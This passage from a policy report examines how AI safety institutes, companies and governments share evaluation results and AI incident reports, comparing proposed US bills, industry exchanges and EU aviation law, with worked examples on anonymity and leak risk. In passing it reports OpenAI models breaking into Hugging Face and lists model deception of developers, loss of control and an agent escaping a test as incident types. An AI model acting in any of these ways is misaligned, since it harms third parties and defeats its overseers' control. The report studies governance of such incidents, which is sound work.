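| Withhold by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The reasoning depends heavily on developers' goodwill, which an institute could lose by sharing too widely. Thurnherr accepts that the balance would change if institutes gained the power to compel developers, or if the British and American institutes lost their privileged access. AISI nearly lost its access in September 2026.

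Mythos also shows a problem with using release as the dividing line. Anthropic put Mythos Preview into use at about 50 organisations but never offered it to the public. If that counts as deployment, the scheme would have AISI weigh each result before sharing it with allied institutes. AISI instead published its headline results, including success rates and the limits of the tests, but withheld the detail that would help someone repeat the attacks. The level of detail in a result probably matters more than whether the model has been released.

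Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief, apply a similar approach to AISI and the EU's AI Office. They distinguish four levels of engagement:

| Level | What the two bodies do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Work on a problem together | Test released models jointly |
| Coordination | Adapt their work to each other's | Agree who evaluates which systems |
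| Communication | Inform each other, without expecting a response | Share testing tools and incidents reported at home |
| Separation | Work independently | Run tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model |

They recommend separation when wider sharing would expose secrets, when the burdens of cooperation outweigh its benefits, or when the two sides have different priorities. They also point out that AISI holds companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that voluntarily discloses a fault to AISI may not want that information to reach an office that can fine it.

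Under these proposals, AISI would probably still have tested Mythos Preview alone, since the test required special access. The AI Office might have had the same testing software and agreed methods, which would have made it a more useful partner when it approached Anthropic itself. But it would have had no right to AISI's unpublished results. To share information with AISI, the AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement under the AI Act.

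Both schemes cover exchange between bodies that specialise in AI, and neither deals with sectoral supervisors. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank appear in them only as part of the government that an institute might inform. This omission is important because a safety institute can measure a danger to banks but cannot order a bank to act on it.

### Evidence that METR could not publish

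METR, the research organisation that had examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion, also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data in return for the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

Anthropic used that right in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

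Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it noted. The November subject was more commercially sensitive, though, because a rival could copy a method for doing research faster.

The redactions matter because the evidence was ambiguous, and readers need to see it to choose between interpretations. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already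 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A supervisor would want to examine a disagreement like that for itself.

No secrecy statute applied to METR, because it is not a public authority, but its contract limited what it could share. Unlike most confidentiality rules, the contract let METR publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An authority with legal powers, such as the AI Office, therefore knows roughly what to demand from Anthropic. The Federal Reserve had no such list when the Bank of England withheld Price Waterhouse's findings on BCCI. Safety institutes could ask developers for the same term, with little risk to trade secrets.

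### The cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models in the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, independently of the other, mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. The companies say in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

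The public first heard of the findings on 2 December, from American agencies. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief (2026). On 5 December the government and the companies coordinated new statements to calm the markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

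The American government and the two companies controlled who could learn more. The joint statement mentions no other government, so it is unclear whether any foreign authority learned more than the public did. Classification may have been one barrier, given the NSA's involvement, but neither side has said so.

The argument for telling few people is stronger here than it was for Mythos. A criminal can learn from a score on a simulated attack that a model is useful, but still needs the model. Anyone who understands a mathematical method for breaking encryption can use it, and no company can withdraw it after a leak. Attackers would know where to look if they got even a hint about which algorithm is weak. Thurnherr raises the same concern about test results, which can point hostile researchers to ideas they would not otherwise have pursued.

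But keeping these weaknesses secret helps only until somebody else finds them. Two companies found them separately, so a third could too. The companies say that labs outside America are also doing research. They plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, and banks that start later will be exposed for longer.

An example with invented figures shows how the number of recipients affects the balance. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance each month of finding the method themselves, which comes to 30% over the seven months to the end of June 2027. Each authority that receives the method has an independent 2% chance per year of leaking it. Sharing is worthwhile only if it lets authorities reduce the damage from an attack by enough to make up for the extra risk:

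| Authorities told | Chance that attackers get the method by July 2027 | Reduction in damage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – |
| 5 | 34% | 12% |
| 20 | 45% | 33% |

Five well-chosen authorities could easily reduce the damage by 12%, for example by making the most exposed banks replace their encryption first. Another 15 seem less likely to add enough to justify the extra leaks, unless they supervise systems that the first five cannot reach. Bailey warned about Mythos that no country could protect itself by dealing only with its own banks, because banks are so interconnected.

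Most supervisors do not need the method. To set priorities, the European Central Bank would need to know which algorithms are affected and how long banks have to replace them, and it could keep both facts confidential under its existing secrecy duty. If these facts leaked, they would help an attacker, but much less than the method would. Without them, a supervisor can only tell every bank to replace everything quickly, and hurried changes to payment systems can cause failures.

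## Proposals for shared reporting of AI incidents

Companies, researchers and legislators have proposed several systems for collecting and sharing reports of AI incidents, but few exist yet. The proposals differ on who reports, which authorities can read the reports, whether those authorities learn the developer's name, who may pass a report on, and whether anyone can use it against its author.

### What exists and what is only proposed

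The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in February 2025. It is a template with 29 criteria for describing an incident, the harm and the AI system involved. Countries can adapt it to their own laws and decide who must report and who may read the reports. A common format would let authorities count reports from different countries together, as VigiBase allows for drug reactions.

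The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a system through which AI companies share safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 and that six of them have tested the system: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can share vulnerabilities (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats (such as attempts to steal a model) and dangerous capabilities (such as helping with biological weapons). Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The companies are giving their rivals the kind of capability information that supervisors have struggled to obtain, and the Forum is still exploring how to share it with governments. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements,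 but its brief gives no figures.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress create a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not regulate companies, would probably run it. Companies, researchers and members of the public could submit reports, and could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Contributors who let others see a redacted version of their report would get fuller or faster access to other people's reports. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

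Hub staff could also send reports to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues call for steps to minimise retribution but do not propose a ban on using the reports. A company might reasonably doubt that it would benefit from reporting to a neutral agency that can pass the report to a prosecutor.

The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a bill that Representative Deborah Ross introduced in June 2026, would have NIST set up voluntary reporting and a national database of AI flaws. It has a similar gap, with no rule on confidentiality or on using a report against the company that sent it.

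Other bills in Congress would make reporting compulsory. Sponsors introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to or theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer. The list is much like the one in California's law, but only one of its four kinds requires harm, compared with three of California's four. The Hugging Face intrusion might well have counted as a loss of control.

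A bill in Congress would give AI developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) adds that this official would have to set up a confidential reporting channel within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Trahan has since revised the bill.

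Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an incident before the company had decided whether to report it. But it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give them more reason to be careful about what they write down. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to report the same incident to several governments.

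In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Each government can share only what it knows. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, argues that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Until that changes, the United States may have little to share.

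The British government's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use.

### The European aviation model

European aviation already has detailed answers to most of the questions these proposals leave open. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They normally have 72 hours to report and can do so to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national aviation authority. A voluntary system accepts reports of anything else the reporter considers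 a hazard.

If an employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. National authorities keep personal details out of their databases, then put the reports into a European repository that aviation authorities throughout the EU can read. Airlines and manufacturers can ask for information about their own equipment and operations, but usually get only aggregated or anonymised information about anyone else's.

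The regulation also bars authorities from using the reports to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than improving aviation safety. Subject to national criminal law, member states must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only from a report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

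Another bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would set a seven-day reporting deadline and fines of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence (PolicyRisk, *AI Incident Reporting Act*). The public could not see the reports, but the Secretary of Commerce could use them for enforcement.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | National hub | AI Incident Reporting Act | EU aviation law |
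|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use | Proposed | Proposed | In force |
| Who reports? | Six AI companies | Anyone | Designated developers | Aviation staff and companies, or anyone voluntarily |
| Which authorities can read the reports? | None so far | NIST and agencies it chooses | Commerce Department | Aviation authorities across the EU |
| Who learns the company's name? | Hard to hide among six members | Hub staff only, if the company prefers | Commerce Department, but not the public | The authority, but usually not other companies |
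| Who may pass reports on? | Members may use them only for safety and security | Hub staff | The department may not make them public | Authorities, through a shared database |
| Can anyone use a report against its author? | No regulator receives it | Possibly | Yes, for enforcement | Generally not |

Aviation authorities can share reports widely partly because EU law restricts what every recipient may do with them, whereas the AI proposals mostly restrict who may see a report.

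### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares them on seven features, including who reports, how anonymous reporters are and what happens after a report. Wei and Heim chose the systems for their potential lessons and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their work is more useful for generating design ideas than for proving which design leads to fewer accidents.

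Few of the reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible for them. An agency needs names and evidence to punish anyone, but people report more freely to an agency that cannot punish them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

The best-known system for learning from incidents is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, removes identifying details, and keeps most reports from being used in the aviation regulator's enforcement cases. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, so confidentiality and a neutral operator are evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

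The aviation system may also be hard to copy for AI because it covers one industry, whereas a general-purpose model can cause harm in many. A partial solution could be a single contact point like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and sends each to the agency responsible. By contrast, American cybersecurity has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, which makes the data hard to combine. An AI contact point could send a hospital incident to the medicines or device regulator and a bank incident to the bank supervisor, while keeping reports about the same model together.

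The contact point would also need to accept reports from people outside the companies. In a European poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A system that accepts reports only from developers will miss incidents that their monitoring misses, unless users complain to the developer and the developer passes the complaint on.

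### Counting the rules across countries

Most governments have few AI incident reports to share, because few countries require them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the EU, but not the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. The researchers recorded a rule as absent only after a complete search, and had an outside expert check the results for each jurisdiction.

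A review of 20 jurisdictions found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reporting serious AI incidents, and recorded 78 cases where such a provision was absent. Ten of the jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although France and Germany are covered by EU law. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of those are EU rules, and the third covers courts in Brazil. In this sample, no developer outside the EU had a binding duty in force to report a serious incident to anyone.

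Requirements to share capability information are no stronger. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions that require or recommend assessing systemic risk require the assessor to share the results with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not.

Several countries use existing systems to collect reports of AI incidents. South Korea's AI law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, but the country's financial supervisor asks financial firms, in voluntary guidelines, to report some of them through the existing system for financial incidents. This approach is quick to set up, and the supervisor already knows the firms. But the existing system may miss AI failures that cause no outage, data breach or suspicious payment. The reports also go only to the financial supervisor, which has its own secrecy duties.

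The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by an international group with many Chinese members, graded 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to August 2026. Fourteen countries had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing standards. Only seven had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. These grades are not directly comparable with Schwab and colleagues' counts, which exclude near misses and cover different countries. The grades reflect whether an arrangement appears in public documents, not whether anyone has used it.

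Countries with reporting rules may still define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that the OECD defines an incident by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes harm that nearly happened. If an agent escapes from a test and somebody stops it before it causes harm, the escape may appear in the database but not in statistics that use the OECD definition.

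There is also no agreement on whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many. Suppose a faulty update affects 100 hospitals in each of three countries. If one authority records a single incident and the other two record 100 each, the pooled total is 201, and the first country appears almost unaffected. Sidhu and colleagues consider it useful to have different ways of classifying incidents, since each helps answer a different question, but they see conflicting definitions as a problem because the definition determines who must report.

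### Removing names when there are five developers

Removing names works well when many organisations could have filed the same report. AI has only a handful of developers of the largest models. Suppose there are five, and a report leaves out the company's name but mentions whether anyone can download the model and whether it was working as a shopping assistant:

| Developer | Downloadable model | Shopping assistant |
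|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | No | No |
| D | Yes | Yes |
| E | Yes | No |

If all five developers are equally likely to have had the incident, a reader with no further details has a 20% chance of guessing which one did. Each detail divides the developers into groups, and the reader's chance becomes the number of groups divided by the number of developers. Knowing whether the model is downloadable creates two groups, so the chance is 2/5, or 40%. Knowing both details creates four groups, which raises the chance to 4/5, or 80%.

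Readers can then be certain when an incident happened at C, D or E. If it happened at A or B, the public cannot tell which, but A and B can, because each knows whether the incident was its own. If the same two details described one of 500 hospitals, they would create at most four groups, and a reader would have at most a 4 in 500 (0.8%) chance of identifying the hospital.

Under the EU aviation regulation, anonymising a report includes removing details from which a reader could infer who made it. Applied strictly to the five developers, this would probably also remove much of the account of what went wrong. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists, with contributions from 23 experts, what investigators need to know about attacks on AI agents, including the agent's tools, permissions, memory, connected systems and software versions. A rival engineer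 could probably recognise a company's product from half of these. Yet supervisors cannot link related incidents without the model's name and version.

Partial anonymity can also be unfair. If a report about company A could also describe company B, customers may suspect both, so B has a reason to want A named. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argued more broadly in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

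Removing personal names is still worthwhile. It protects patients and customers because there are many of them, but it protects an engineer less well if only four people ran the test.

### Showing different readers different parts

The alternative to hiding the developer from everyone is tiered access, in which each reader sees only what their job requires. European medicines and aviation authorities already do this. For AI, the tiers might look like this:

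| Reader | What they would see | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that receives the report | Everything, including the company's name and technical logs | A legal duty of secrecy |
| Supervisors of affected industries | The company, model version, failure and any temporary fix | Use only to prevent harm |
| Safety institutes | Technical details needed to reproduce the failure | Secure storage and no customer data |
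| Other developers | How the failure happens and how to prevent it | No sharing of attack methods before a fix exists |
| The public | Yearly totals by type of harm | No category small enough to identify a company |

Without seeing the developer's code or its customers' conversations, a bank supervisor could then learn that a particular version of a model makes dangerous errors. As with drug reports, a shared case number on every version of a report would help authorities spot duplicates.

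Developers and supervisors will tend to disagree about which fields go in which tier, because developers will tend to claim trade secrecy for fields that supervisors consider necessary. Lawmakers could settle most of these disputes in advance by listing the fields, as European medicines regulators have done, and leave only unusual cases to officials.

Tiered access also concentrates valuable information in one place. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned about data leaks and attacks on the reporting system. An intruder who reached the top tier would find descriptions of how to make several companies' models fail. The receiving authority could reduce this risk by leaving the most dangerous details with the developer and inspecting them there when necessary.

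### Whether wider sharing makes reports less candid

Tiered access lets more officials know which company failed, so companies may report less or write less down. McGregor (2026) explains the legal reason in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. Someone who sues over a faulty product must show that it caused harm, and the company's own record of harm is ideal evidence, which courts can order it to hand over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor thinks such cases are making the companies that best understand AI failures the most reluctant to document them.

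Wei and Heim write that companies and individuals in other industries often cite fear of liability as a reason not to report. They also cite research suggesting that some firms deliberately keep fewer records because a court might demand them. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This incentive is plausible, although the Forum's members have an interest in avoiding such duties.

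One proposal is to ban the use of incident reports in lawsuits. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not demand the report. The survey did not measure whether they actually reported more, and an individual doctor's worries may differ from those of a company with a large legal department. A ban would also disadvantage injured people, who may have no other way to learn what the company knew.

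Lawmakers could specify that a report is not an admission, as the AI Office's template already does, while still letting a patient's lawyer demand the original logs and question the engineers. This would weaken the incentive to avoid reporting. It would do less to weaken the incentive to keep poor logs, so the law would also have to specify which records developers must keep, as GovAI's brief recommends.

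Safe harbours have a mixed record. American aviation's success suggests that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the promise not to punish them. But pilots risk their own careers, while an AI company may worry more about rivals and customers, and a regulator's promise does not bind them. The failure of the railway reporting system is another reason to doubt that a safe harbour would work for AI companies.

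Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, told Bloomberg Government that reporting can reduce legal risk, because a company that learned from others' incidents and improved its product would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. But the same record could hurt a company that read about a danger and did nothing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries that reporting could invite litigation, would prefer a narrower system focused on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

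Compulsory reporting depends less on goodwill. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer data breach complaints. So companies respond to reporting duties, but they also use the exemptions. These results measure the number of complaints and do not show whether the companies' reports were candid.

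McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because they already have procedures for these and companies object less. This would be easier to pass but would leave out harms that involve no attack, such as a credit-scoring system that discriminates. He also advises companies to have their lawyers turn internal incident reports into new engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer, though supervisors would not learn what had gone wrong.

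Combining these replies seems more promising than relying on any one of them. Developers would have to report serious incidents or face penalties. They could report near misses voluntarily, under a promise that nobody would punish them for what they disclosed. That promise would have to bind everyone who later receives the report. If the Commerce Department promised not to fine a developer but could send the report to the Federal Trade Commission, which had made no such promise, the developer's lawyers would advise it to write the report as if it were going directly to the Commission.
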